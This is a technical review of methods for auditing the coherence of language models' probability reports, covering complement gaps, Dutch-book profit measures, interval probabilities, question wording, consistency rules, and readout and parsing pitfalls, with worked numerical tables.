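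Direct evidence supports the match between venues and question formats. Dragonevskiy gave four small open models the same statements as yes/no questions in Russian and as true/false questions in English. An opponent who bought at the lower probability and sold at the higher one would have made an average of 0.15 per unit staked against Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.064 against the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The stake covers both sides of the trade, so the two probabilities differed by about 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.13 for the larger.

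Violations within a single format were much smaller overall, with a median across several logical rules of at most 0.024 for each of the four models. But this median doesn't reflect large failures on negation. In the Russian format, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a median violation of 0.47 on pairs of a statement and its negation, which corresponds to a complement gap of about 0.94, either positive or negative.

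Both formats used the first-token readout, so this experiment doesn't compare readouts. But Qwen3.8-27B made opposite errors in its first-token reports and its written numbers, which suggests that the analogy extends to readouts. As with markets, a large difference between venues can also mean that the comparison is flawed. Dragonevskiy discarded one run because an answer option shared its first token with the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. The bets across formats exposed this mistake, which the usual check on how much probability fell on valid answers had missed.

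### Reconciling the answers

On Polymarket, Gebele and colleagues found far fewer violations on the side where traders could convert their contracts. If the analogy holds, a model should be more consistent when it has to reconcile its answers. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its complement in one query reduced incoherence, and asking about all 14 events in the set nearly eliminated it. Pairing events with a looser logical connection made incoherence worse, so the improvement doesn't come simply from asking two questions at once.

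The joint answers don't show which of the separate ones was wrong, though, and most users will only ever see a separate answer.

Software can also reconcile the numbers afterwards. Dragonevskiy proves that moving a set of incoherent reports to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, reduces their total squared error whatever happens. For the bill, this means replacing 0.62 and 0.48 with 0.57 and 0.43:

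| | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Bill passes | 0.3748 | 0.3698 |
| Bill does not pass | 0.6548 | 0.6498 |

The guaranteed improvement is only 0.005, and it may not produce more correct answers. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.25 in another. Replacing both with their average, 0.40, reduces the total squared error from 0.765 to 0.72, but both answers are now below 0.5 and count as wrong, whereas the first was correct before. Something like this may have happened when Dragonevskiy applied a similar adjustment to a small model's answers. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

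Reconciling answers two at a time can also leave inconsistencies. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Reconciling each answer with the next gives about 0.55 for the first question and 0.65 for the second, which still disagree.

### Interval probabilities and the overlap test

A dealer can consistently bid 0.58 and ask 0.61 for the same contract. Interval probabilities extend this idea to forecasters. *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) defines an event's lower probability as the price below which a person is disposed to buy a ticket worth 1.00 if the event happens. The upper probability is the price above which the person is disposed to sell that ticket. Between the two prices, the person may reasonably trade or refuse. If the two are equal, their shared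 value is an ordinary probability, which Miranda calls a fair price in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*.

Intervals avoid sure loss if at least one coherent set of probabilities fits inside all of them. Suppose the interval for an event runs from $a$ to $b$ and the interval for its complement runs from $c$ to $d$. The complement's interval implies that the event's probability is between $1-d$ and $1-c$. So the intervals avoid sure loss exactly when this implied range overlaps with the range from $a$ to $b$:

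$$\max(a,\,1-d) \le \min(b,\,1-c).$$

This is equivalent to requiring $a+c \le 1 \le b+d$. Here are two cases:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Bill passes | 0.55 to 0.63 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| Bill does not pass | 0.40 to 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.56 |
| Range for passing implied by the second row | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| Values that fit both ranges for passing | 0.55 to 0.60 | None |
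| Sum of the lower values | 0.95 | 1.03 |

In the second case, an opponent can sell the forecaster both tickets for just under 1.03 and pay out only 1.00. Dragonevskiy notes that intervals containing no coherent value are incoherent however wide they are, while a wide interval that does contain one can be an honest statement of ignorance.

The same test works for any partition. The lower values must sum to at most one and the upper values to at least one. Three candidates, each with an interval of 0.2 to 0.5, pass because their lower values sum to 0.6 and their upper values to 1.5.

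Avoiding a sure loss is a weak requirement. Walley also defines a stronger one, coherence, which the first case fails. Somebody willing to buy "does not pass" for 0.40 is in effect willing to sell "passes" for 0.60, because the two trades have the same result, but this person's stated selling price for "passes" is 0.63. No opponent can use the mismatch to make a sure profit, but the intervals don't fully agree. Tightening them to 0.55 to 0.60 for passing and 0.40 to 0.45 for not passing fixes this.

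A model can state a probability interval when asked. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models for the smallest and largest plausible probability of each possible answer. Their software repeated the request until the lower values summed to at most one, so we can't tell from the final intervals whether the model was consistent to begin with.

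The stated intervals seem to contain information that single numbers lack. Yang and colleagues gave models puzzles in which a hidden rule turned APPLE into BQQMF, then randomly changed some output letters to lower case. The models' ordinary uncertainty scores rose with this noise, while a score based on the lower probabilities stayed flat. The second score should stay flat, because it is meant to measure what the model doesn't know about the rule, not the randomness of the task.

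They also asked models for the highest price they would pay for a bet on each answer, and required the prices to sum to exactly $1.00. In Walley's theory, these prices are lower probabilities, which can sum to 0.90 without inconsistency. Requiring them to sum to $1.00 rules out a spread between buying and selling prices.

### Why overlapping answers are not enough

An auditor usually has single numbers from several runs or wordings, and can form a range from the smallest and the largest. If the ranges for an event and its complement overlap, that does not show the model is coherent, because the ranges only summarize observed answers and were not chosen the way a dealer chooses a spread.

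A wider gap between bid and ask protects a dealer, but a wider gap between a model's answers to two wordings of the same question makes the model easier to exploit. If a dealer bids 0.55 and asks 0.63, an opponent who trades on both sides buys at 0.63, sells at 0.55 and loses 0.08. Now suppose a model answers 0.55 to one wording and 0.63 to the other, and will both buy and sell at each price. The opponent can then buy at 0.55, sell at 0.63 and make a sure profit of 0.08.

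Observed ranges can also widen as the auditor adds prompts. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, built intervals from the lowest and highest probabilities given by several versions of a model. They note that adding a version can widen an interval but never narrow it, so intervals are comparable only when they come from the same number of versions. The same applies to prompts. In the second case above, one extra wording that produced 0.44 for "does not pass" would stretch that range to 0.44 to 0.56. The implied range for passing would then be the same, which overlaps with 0.55 to 0.63, so the model would pass the test.

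With enough prompts, almost any model whose answers vary will pass. Suppose a model's answers average 0.59 for an event and 0.52 for its complement, with independent, normally distributed variation that has a standard deviation of 0.03:

| Wordings per question | Expected lowest answer for the event | Expected lowest answer for the complement | Sum | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.485 | 1.04 | Fail |
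| 100 | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.96 | Pass |

The average complement gap is 0.11 in both rows. The model is no more consistent with 100 wordings than with five.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If the lowest answers sum to more than one, every other pairing of the recorded answers does too, so no choice among those wordings would have produced a coherent pair. The cause could still be the readout or something all the prompts share.

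An overlap between two intervals also doesn't show what the model "really" believes. Walley argues that in most problems it is misleading to treat an interval as bounds on a hidden exact probability. In the first case, only the values from 0.55 to 0.60 are compatible with both intervals, and the model may have no exact probability.

### Where the comparison fails

A language model has no traders to correct its probabilities. When somebody buys an underpriced set of contracts, the purchase tends to push the prices up and close the gap. A user who notices that a model's answers of 0.62 and 0.48 sum to 1.10 can adjust the numbers, but the next user will get the same answers. A persistent gap in a busy market suggests that something is stopping traders from closing it, but a persistent gap in a model needs no such explanation.

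A developer can add a simulated trader to a model's training. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty equal to the profit that such a trader could make by betting against the model's answers. In two of the first four runs, the model became more consistent but less accurate, for example by giving every statement a probability near 0.5. Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty for errors on known facts. With both penalties, the median violation on negated statements was 0.0015, compared with 0.118 with the second penalty alone. Two of the ten runs still missed the target for stability. Competition between traders in a market doesn't need supervision from known facts, and it continues for as long as the market is open.

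A language model's probability reports also involve none of the spreads and fees that create a no-arbitrage band in markets. Only rounding can create a similar band, and it is usually narrow. If two probabilities that should sum to one are each rounded to a whole percentage, their sum can be off by at most 0.01. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of profit per unit staked, but they measured an average of about 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B.

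Capital lock-up has no counterpart in language models either. In a market, a full set of contracts can reasonably cost less when payment is further away, but a model ties up no money by answering a question about 2036. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. Average incoherence was 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 respectively, so it didn't grow with the wait the way a discount for lock-up would.

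Finally, Walley's definitions concern prices at which somebody is disposed to trade, but Andrews and Sarkar prompted the model only for a probability. The model never offered to bet, so the auditor supplies the bets, the stakes and the opponent.

A dealer who asks 0.515 for both YES and NO is acting rationally, because the 0.03 by which the prices exceed 1 protects against losses to better-informed customers. A language model has no such customers, so if it reports 0.515 for both outcomes, the extra 0.03 needs another explanation.

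## Writing the questions and choosing a measure

Suppose a model gives 0.55 to "the bridge opens by 31 March" and 0.35 to "the bridge opens after 31 March". These reports can be coherent even though they sum to 0.90, because the bridge might never open.

| What happens | "Opens by 31 March" | "Opens after 31 March" | "Does not open by 31 March" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens on or before 31 March | True | False | False |
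| Opens later | False | True | True |
| Never opens | False | False | True |

A model that assigns a probability of 0.10 to the bridge never opening should produce exactly this total. The complement of "opens by 31 March" is "does not open by 31 March", because exactly one of the two is true in every row. An auditor can draw up the same table for any pair of questions, and should do so before putting them to the model.

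### Exact complements

Two questions can have different deadlines even when they seem to share one. Paleka and colleagues give an example question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars, in which the deadline is "before 2030" in the title but 31 December 2030 in the detailed criteria. If someone wrote the complement from the title alone, a landing in the middle of 2030 would make both statements true, and coherent reports would sum to more than one. Relative deadlines such as "within six months" can also differ, because the two conversations may start on different days. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this by stating in every prompt the date on which the model is forecasting.

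Replacing "not" with another wording often changes the event. "The bridge is closed on 31 March" isn't the complement of "the bridge opens by 31 March", since both would be true if the bridge opened on 10 March and a storm closed it on 31 March.

Some events have void outcomes, such as a cancelled match or a company that leaves the stock exchange. The auditor can assign the void outcome to either question, but has to do it explicitly. Another example question from Paleka and colleagues, about a Russian crewed mission to the Moon, resolves as No if the evidence is ambiguous. If the complement repeated that clause, ambiguous evidence would make both answers No, so the complement has to resolve as Yes in that case.

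The alternative is to exclude the void outcome from both questions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about stock returns years ahead, they told it to condition every probability on the stock still being listed with a valid return on the target day, and to put no probability on delisting. The two reported probabilities should then sum to one again.

Negating a question that is already negative produces a double negative. The literal negation of "the committee fails to approve the merger by June" is "the committee does not fail to approve the merger by June", but "the committee approves the merger by June" means the same thing and is harder to misread. Negative yes/no questions can also make the answer ambiguous. If the auditor asks "Will the bridge not open by 31 March?", "no" could mean either that the bridge won't open by then or that it will. It is safer to ask for the probability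 that a statement is true.

The complement of a conditional question keeps the condition and negates only the outcome. For example, an auditor might ask a model for the probability that the space industry's annual revenue exceeds $1 trillion by the end of 2027, given that the Democrats win the House. The complement is the probability that revenue doesn't exceed $1 trillion by then, given that the Democrats win the House. If the auditor negates the condition instead, the model can consistently report 0.05 for both questions.

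"If" is also more ambiguous than "given that". In formal logic, "if the Democrats win, revenue exceeds $1 trillion" counts as true whenever the Democrats lose. With a 0.5 chance of a Democratic win and a 0.05 chance of high revenue given that win, the formal statement has a probability of 0.525, far from the 0.05 the auditor wants.

Finally, both questions should put the model in the same role. Andrews recommends using one role for each batch, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

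### Generating linked questions in bulk

Writing tables by hand is impractical for thousands of questions, so Paleka and colleagues automated most of the work with GPT-4o. They started with base questions, each with a title, detailed criteria and a resolution date. They collected over 500 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, generated 2,621 from news articles, and had GPT-4o invent another 1,000 about events up to 2028. GPT-4o also discarded questions whose criteria were unclear or didn't match the title, which left only 242 of the platform questions.

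GPT-4o then wrote the linked questions. Some, such as negations, needed one base question, and others combined two. Random combinations tend to be strange, so a model scored each pairing from 0 to 10 for how sensible it was. An election result pairs sensibly with next year's economic growth, but not with the deadlift record. For each type of check that combined questions, the software kept the 200 best of 2,000 combinations. The prompts required a combined question to repeat every detail of the original questions, because the forecaster would never see the originals.

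The model that checked the logic of each set had worked examples in its instructions. One concerns whether "at least half of the world's population lives in Asia by 2050" implies "Asia has at least 3 billion residents by 2050". It does only if one also assumes a world population of at least 6 billion.

A model can make mistakes in this check. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, reused some of these questions and moved sets of model answers to the nearest coherent values. Dragonevskiy proved that this reduces the total squared error if the outcomes obey the logical rule. The error fell for negations and "A and B" questions, but not for "A or B" questions. Kotawala attributes the exception to a small share of "A or B" sets whose recorded outcomes break the rule. The result was statistically borderline, so this is only weak evidence. Once the events have settled, though,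 an auditor can check directly whether the recorded outcomes in each set are logically possible.

Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's next daily return into four ranges and built every event by combining ranges, which gives 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The relations between the events follow from the construction, so they didn't need a model to check the logic. This works well for returns or temperatures but is hard to do for most political questions.

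### Which rules to test

A set of reports can satisfy the complement rule and still break others. The table lists seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues test, plus the partition rule. $P(A)$ is the model's report for event $A$.

| Rule | Condition | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | Reports that shift when the question is negated |
| Paraphrase | $P(A) = P(A')$ for two wordings of one event | Reports that depend on the description |
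| Consequence | $P(A) \le P(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | Events ranked in the wrong order |
| Partition | $\sum_i P(A_i) = 1$ | A small lean repeated over many options |
| Conjunction | $\max(P(A)+P(B)-1,\,0) \le P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(P(A),P(B))$ | A combination rated likelier than one of its parts |
| And-or | $P(A)+P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B)$ | Errors too small to break the conjunction limits |
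| Product | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | Conditional reports that don't fit the joint ones |
| Total probability | $P(A) = P(A \mid B)P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)(1-P(B))$ | An overall report that ignores what the model would say in each case |

The most basic rule, in a sense, is that a model should give the same probability to paraphrases of the same question. A model might answer 0.6 and 0.4 to a question and its negation in one wording, and 0.5 and 0.5 in another. Both pairs satisfy the complement rule, but the model has given one event two probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) treats agreement between paraphrases as a precondition for the other rules. Bets pay out on events, so if a model's probabilities depend on how an event is described, there is no single set of event probabilities for the other rules to constrain.

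The partition rule can reveal inconsistencies that separate complement checks miss. Suppose a model reports 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 for three candidates, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 for their complements. Each candidate's report and its complement sum to 1, but the reports for the three candidates sum to 1.1.

The conjunction rule is easy to pass because it only sets limits. If the reports are 0.6 for $A$ and 0.7 for $B$, any report from 0.3 to 0.6 for "A and B" satisfies it. The and-or rule is stricter because it is an equation, but reports can satisfy it and still break the limits. For example, reports of 0.3 for $A$, 0.6 for $B$, 0.4 for "A and B" and 0.5 for "A or B" satisfy the equation but make "A and B" more probable than $A$.

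Total probability is the rule to use when a model will receive news and update. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a rate cut, 0.2 to a recession if rates are cut, and 0.7 to a recession if they aren't. Its overall probability for a recession should then be 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.50. If it instead reports 0.40 for a recession and 0.60 for no recession, it violates total probability but satisfies the complement rule, because the two reports sum to 1.

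It's useful to check how a trivial forecaster would do. A model that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten rules in the full list. It fails the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, and it fails any partition with three or more members.

Improving a model on one rule can make it worse on others. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to negated questions four times, its average violation of the complement rule fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but its average violation of the product rule rose from 0.062 to 0.131. The rules also differ in how well their violations predict accuracy. Across forecasters, the correlation between product-rule violations and the Brier score was 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the complement rule, the correlations were 0.60 on platform questions and −0.36 on news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested few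 forecasters, so the exact values may not carry over, but an auditor using coherence as a sign of accuracy should include the conditional questions needed to test the product rule.

### Four ways to measure a violation

Let $p$ be the reported probability of an event and $q$ the reported probability of its complement. Reporting $q$ implies a probability of $1-q$ for the event, and every measure compares $p$ with $1-q$.

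The absolute gap is the size of the complement gap:

$$|p + q - 1|$$

The log-odds residual compares the odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the residual is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds:

$$R = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

A residual of zero means that the reports agree. A residual of 0.69 means that one set of odds is twice the other.

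Paleka and colleagues base their arbitrage measure on a market maker. At fixed prices, an opponent could repeat a Dutch book without limit and make an infinite profit, so they assume that prices move as the opponent trades. Under a logarithmic market maker, an opponent who moves an event's price from $p$ to $p'$ receives $\ln p' - \ln p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p') - \ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Now let the opponent move the event to $x$ and its complement to $1-x$. The total profit is

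$$2\ln x - \ln p - \ln(1-q) \quad\text{if the event happens,}$$

$$2\ln(1-x) - \ln(1-p) - \ln q \quad\text{if it does not.}$$

Raising $x$ increases one profit and lowers the other, so the opponent guarantees the most by choosing the $x$ that makes them equal. Solving for that $x$ and substituting it back gives

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

The linear-programming Dutch-book profit, which Andrews and Sarkar use, keeps prices fixed and limits the bets. The stakes may add up to at most one unit, counting bets against an event as positive. For reports $p_i$ on any number of events,

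$$L = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

where $b_i$ is the stake on event $i$, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. A computer can solve this quickly with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear limits.

This profit equals the smallest number d for which some coherent set of probabilities is within d of every report. Suppose d is 0.05. If those coherent probabilities were right, one unit of stakes would earn the opponent at most 0.05 on average, so the guaranteed profit can't be more than 0.05. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to prove that the opponent can always reach this limit.

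Here are the four measures for two pairs with the same absolute gap:

| | 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.02 and 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Absolute gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds residual (size) | 0.41 | 1.90 |
| Arbitrage measure | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Linear-programming profit | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the model reports 0.50 and 0.60 for the two sides, the opponent sells it half a ticket on each, receiving 0.55 and paying out 0.50. If it reports 0.02 and 0.88, the opponent buys half a ticket on each side for 0.45 and collects 0.50. In both cases the profit is 0.05, half the absolute gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1.

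For a single pair, then, linear programming adds nothing to the absolute gap. It becomes useful with larger sets, where it finds the combination of reports that conflicts most. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the next range, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The first two probabilities sum to 0.7833. An opponent could guarantee a profit of about 0.011 by betting a third of a unit on each of the three events, and shifting each report by that amount would make them consistent.

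Adding events to a set can raise this profit but never lower it, so two models can be compared only on the same events. For a partition, the profit is the gap between the total probability and 1, divided by the number of outcomes. A total of 1.10 therefore gives a profit of 0.05 with two outcomes and 0.01 with ten.

None of the four numbers in the table shows whether a report was too high or too low. The reports were too high in one pair and too low in the other, so the auditor should also record the signed gap for each pair. The average signed gap can't replace the sizes of the gaps, though, because these two signed gaps would average to zero.

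### What the scale does to small probabilities

The pair 0.02 and 0.88 looks worse on the logarithmic measures because the model has in effect given the event both a 2% and a 12% chance, and the odds differ by a factor of 6.7. For 0.50 and 0.60, the chances are 50% and 40%, and the odds differ by a factor of 1.5.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, give an approximation that makes the effect of scale easy to see. If $g$ is the complement gap and $m$ is the midpoint between $p$ and $1-q$, then for small gaps

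$$V \approx \frac{g^2}{4m(1-m)}.$$

The denominator is about one near $m = 0.5$ and shrinks as $m$ approaches 0 or 1. The numerator is squared, so near $m = 0.5$ a gap of 0.01 adds only a hundredth as much to $V$ as a gap of 0.10. An average of $V$ over many questions therefore mostly reflects the largest gaps.

The right scale depends on how somebody will use the reports. The difference between 2% and 12% doesn't matter to a user who acts only when a probability exceeds 0.5, but it multiplies the expected loss by six for an insurer pricing a flood. Paleka and colleagues prefer a logarithmic scale because a linear one treats the pair 0.50 and 0.60 like the pair 0.89 and 0.01, which they find counterintuitive for many purposes.

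However, the log-odds residual can exaggerate small discrepancies near 0 and 1. Suppose a model's probability for an event is 0.015, and it rounds its answers for the event and its complement up to whole percentages, giving 0.02 and 0.99. The absolute gap is only 0.01, but the residual is 0.70, larger than for reports of 0.50 and 0.60. The arbitrage measure is less sensitive, at about 0.002. A report of exactly 0 or 1 makes the residual infinite, or undefined if one report is 0 and the other is 1. The auditor then has to replace the extreme report with a value such as 0.001 or 0.999, and that choice largely determines the residual.

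The scale also changes the correction. The smallest squared correction that makes 0.02 and 0.88 sum to 1 adds 0.05 to each, giving 0.07 and 0.93. The correction that corresponds to the arbitrage measure shifts both log-odds by the same amount, giving about 0.05 and 0.95.

### Simulated worlds and the pass mark

Nobody expects a model's reports to sum to exactly one every time, so an auditor may want to know whether a gap is larger than some reasonable amount of scatter. Paleka and colleagues propose a frequentist measure for this. They imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator, which runs $n$ simulated worlds for each question and reports the share in which the event happens. The forecaster uses fresh worlds for every question. (If it counted an event and its complement in the same worlds, the shares would always sum to one.) The measure divides the gap by the scatter that such a forecaster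 would show, leaving out the factor that depends on $n$:

$$v = \frac{|p+q-1|}{\sqrt{p(1-p) + q(1-q) + 0.001}}$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when each report is either 0 or 1. The result is 0.14 for reports of 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.28 for reports of 0.02 and 0.88, although both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.10. The second result is larger because simulated counts vary less for very unlikely events, which makes the same gap more surprising.

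To turn $v$ into a pass or a fail, they set $n$ to 400 and allow 2.58 standard deviations, the usual limit for 99% confidence. The pass mark is then 2.58/√400, or 0.129, and both pairs fail. With 100 simulated worlds instead, it would be 0.258, and the pair 0.50 and 0.60 would pass.

Neither number of worlds is correct, because the model doesn't run a simulator. Paleka and colleagues say that $n$ controls how strict the test is and doesn't estimate any real forecaster's scatter. They chose 400 to match the 0.01 pass mark of their arbitrage measure. They had set that mark to correspond to giving the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. A noise floor measured from a model's own repeated answers has a better basis than a chosen $n$.

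Two measures can give different failure rates even when their pass marks are matched. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the complement check on 58% of platform question sets by the arbitrage measure and 61% by the frequentist one. For total probability, the rates for the same answers were 47% and 69%. A statement that a model "fails 69% of checks" therefore means little without the measure and the pass mark. The auditor should choose both before looking at the answers, and publish the size of the violations along with the failure rate.

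### Systems built from several components

Some systems send different questions to different models and combine the answers. Each model can then be coherent on its own questions while the combined answers are not. Kotawala gives an example in which four specialists each estimated the chance that the largest US AI startup to go public in 2026 would come from one particular sector. The sectors formed a partition, so the four answers should have summed to 1, but no specialist saw the others, and the answers summed to 2.50.

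To measure this, Kotawala takes the straight-line distance from the assembled answers to the nearest coherent set:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{c}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - c_i)^2}$$

where $r_i$ are the assembled reports and $c$ ranges over all coherent sets. In the example, the nearest coherent set lowers each answer by about 0.375, so the distance is about 0.75. The linear-programming profit for the same answers would be 0.375, the size of each correction.

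Checking the components separately is enough only if no logical rule links questions that belong to different components. Kotawala tested this on outcomes of Polymarket events by first making each of four models' own answers coherent, then assigning each outcome at random to one of the models. The assembled answers were incoherent in 94% of cases. With four stronger models, they were incoherent in 98% of cases, although the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

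## How readout and decoding create gaps

Even when two questions are exact complements, the software that turns a model's output into a number can create a gap between the answers. Every readout discards some of the output. If it discards more for one question than for the other, the reported probabilities can fail to sum to 1 even if the model's original answers were consistent.

### First-token probability

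Li and colleagues used a fairly careful version of the first-token readout on Qwen3.8-27B. They ended each question with an instruction to answer yes or no in one word, and collected the probabilities of the 100 most likely next tokens. After stripping spaces and lowercasing the tokens, they added up the probabilities of those that spelled "yes" and, separately, those that spelled "no". Then they divided the yes total by the sum of the two totals, a step called renormalization.

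A vocabulary usually contains several tokens for the same word, so leaving out some spellings can change the reported probability. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.40, "yes" 0.20, "No" 0.10 and "no" 0.27. Counting every spelling gives 0.60/0.97, or 0.62, for yes. Counting only the capitalized tokens gives 0.80, and counting only the lower-case ones gives 0.43. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) scores only the strings YES and NO, and describes the result as a normalization over two strings rather than the model's probability of yes.

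Token mass is the total probability on the tokens that the auditor counts as answers, before renormalization. Here is how low token mass could produce the 0.62 and 0.48 for the bill:

| | Yes | No | Other tokens | Yes after renormalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill passes | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Bill does not pass | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Sum | 0.84 | | | 1.10 |

The complement gap is −0.16 before renormalization and 0.10 after it. Neither number is reliable, because half the probability on the second question went to tokens such as "It" or "Based", which begin longer answers. The second report would be 0.74 if all of those answers were yes and 0.24 if they were all no. The first report could only be between 0.60 and 0.63. The sum could be anything from 0.84 to 1.37, so this readout doesn't show whether the model is inconsistent.

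Even a counted token may begin a different answer from the one it is counted as. "No", for example, could begin "No doubt it will pass". *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) points out that a complete answer can never be more probable than its first token, and may be much less probable, because several answers can begin with the same token. Its method checks whether the model would complete the intended answer, and puts the leftover probability in a separate "other" category instead of renormalizing.

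Many commercial services return probabilities for only the five or 20 most likely tokens, or for none at all. If "yes" isn't on the list, a program that treats missing tokens as zero will report a probability of 0 for an event to which the model assigns a low probability. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability among the missing options, up to a cap. If no valid option appears, it gives every option the same probability. For yes/no questions that would mean 0.50, so failed readouts for an event and its complement would sum to one and look coherent. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) takes the safer approach of flagging any case where the valid answers among the top five tokens total less than 0.90, and leaving it out of analyses that need the whole distribution.

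Renormalization can also introduce arithmetic errors. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) divides each probability by the total, and contrasts this with earlier work that applied softmax to the probabilities. Softmax is meant for logits, and applying it a second time pulls the probabilities toward equal shares. A yes probability of 1/3 becomes 0.417, so coherent answers about three equally likely outcomes would sum to 1.25. A complement pair would still sum to one, so the complement check would not reveal the error.

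The choice of answer words also affects the measured probabilities. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, asked four small models whether a statement followed from some premises, and then whether its negation did. It's possible that neither follows, so the two probabilities don't have to sum to one, but their sum shouldn't depend on the answer words. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average sum was 0.674 with YES and NO, 0.591 with True and False, and 0.548 with Entailed and Refuted. The ranking of the four models stayed the same.

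All of this assumes a question with a short list of possible answers. In an open sentence, a word's probability also depends on how many other words would fit. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, found that the small model SmolLM2-135M gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 as the completion of a sentence about what a computer is not. The completed sentence is obviously true, but they estimate that about 50 other words were plausible there. An auditor who read 0.0055 as the model's probability that a computer isn't an airplane would badly misjudge the model.

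### Written numbers

Under the written-number readout, the model writes a reply, a program called a parser finds the number in it, and the software converts that number to a scale from 0 to 1. The parser is the weak point. Here are some replies to the question of how likely the bill is to pass, with rules that would misread them:

| Reply | Parser's rule | Recorded | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 40% last month and is 62% now." | Take the first number | 0.40 | 0.62 |
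| "0.5%" | Treat any number up to 1 as a probability | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| "There is a 38% chance that it fails." | Take the only number | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| "I can't predict votes." | Use 0.50 if there is no number | 0.50 | No report |

Filbry and colleagues used the default in the last row, recording 0.5 for yes and 0.5 for no whenever a reply had the wrong format. This happened fewer than once in 1,000 replies, so it didn't affect their results. With a model that refuses often, the same rule would create gaps when one reply in a pair failed and hide them when both did. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) instead treated such replies as missing, though no such replies occurred.

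A model can also misread the scale. In preliminary tests for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) found that models sometimes gave higher numbers to less likely events, so their prompts all state what 0 and 100 mean. If a model reversed the scale on only one question of a pair, coherent answers of 0.90 and 0.10 would become 0.90 and 0.90, which sum to 1.80 instead of 1.

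Li and colleagues asked for a JSON object with one probability for yes and one for no. All 960 replies were usable. Their software then scaled the two numbers to sum to 1, which hides any inconsistency between them. If a model wrote 0.7 for yes and 0.5 for no, the software would record 0.58 for yes.

Models also use few distinct numbers. The 960 written answers from Qwen3.8-27B took only eight distinct values, and 70.1% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) also reports eight distinct values for Qwen3-32B's stated confidence in its sentiment labels for movie reviews. More than half of that model's answers were exactly 95%.

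Larger models also favor a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of the questions, but only 79% of its answers to those questions were correct. A value that common is probably to some extent a default rather than a separate judgment each time.

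Merdjanovska and colleagues recover some of the lost detail by using the token probabilities of the digits. For a two-digit percentage, they compute

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot \Pr(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot \Pr(\text{units}=d).$$

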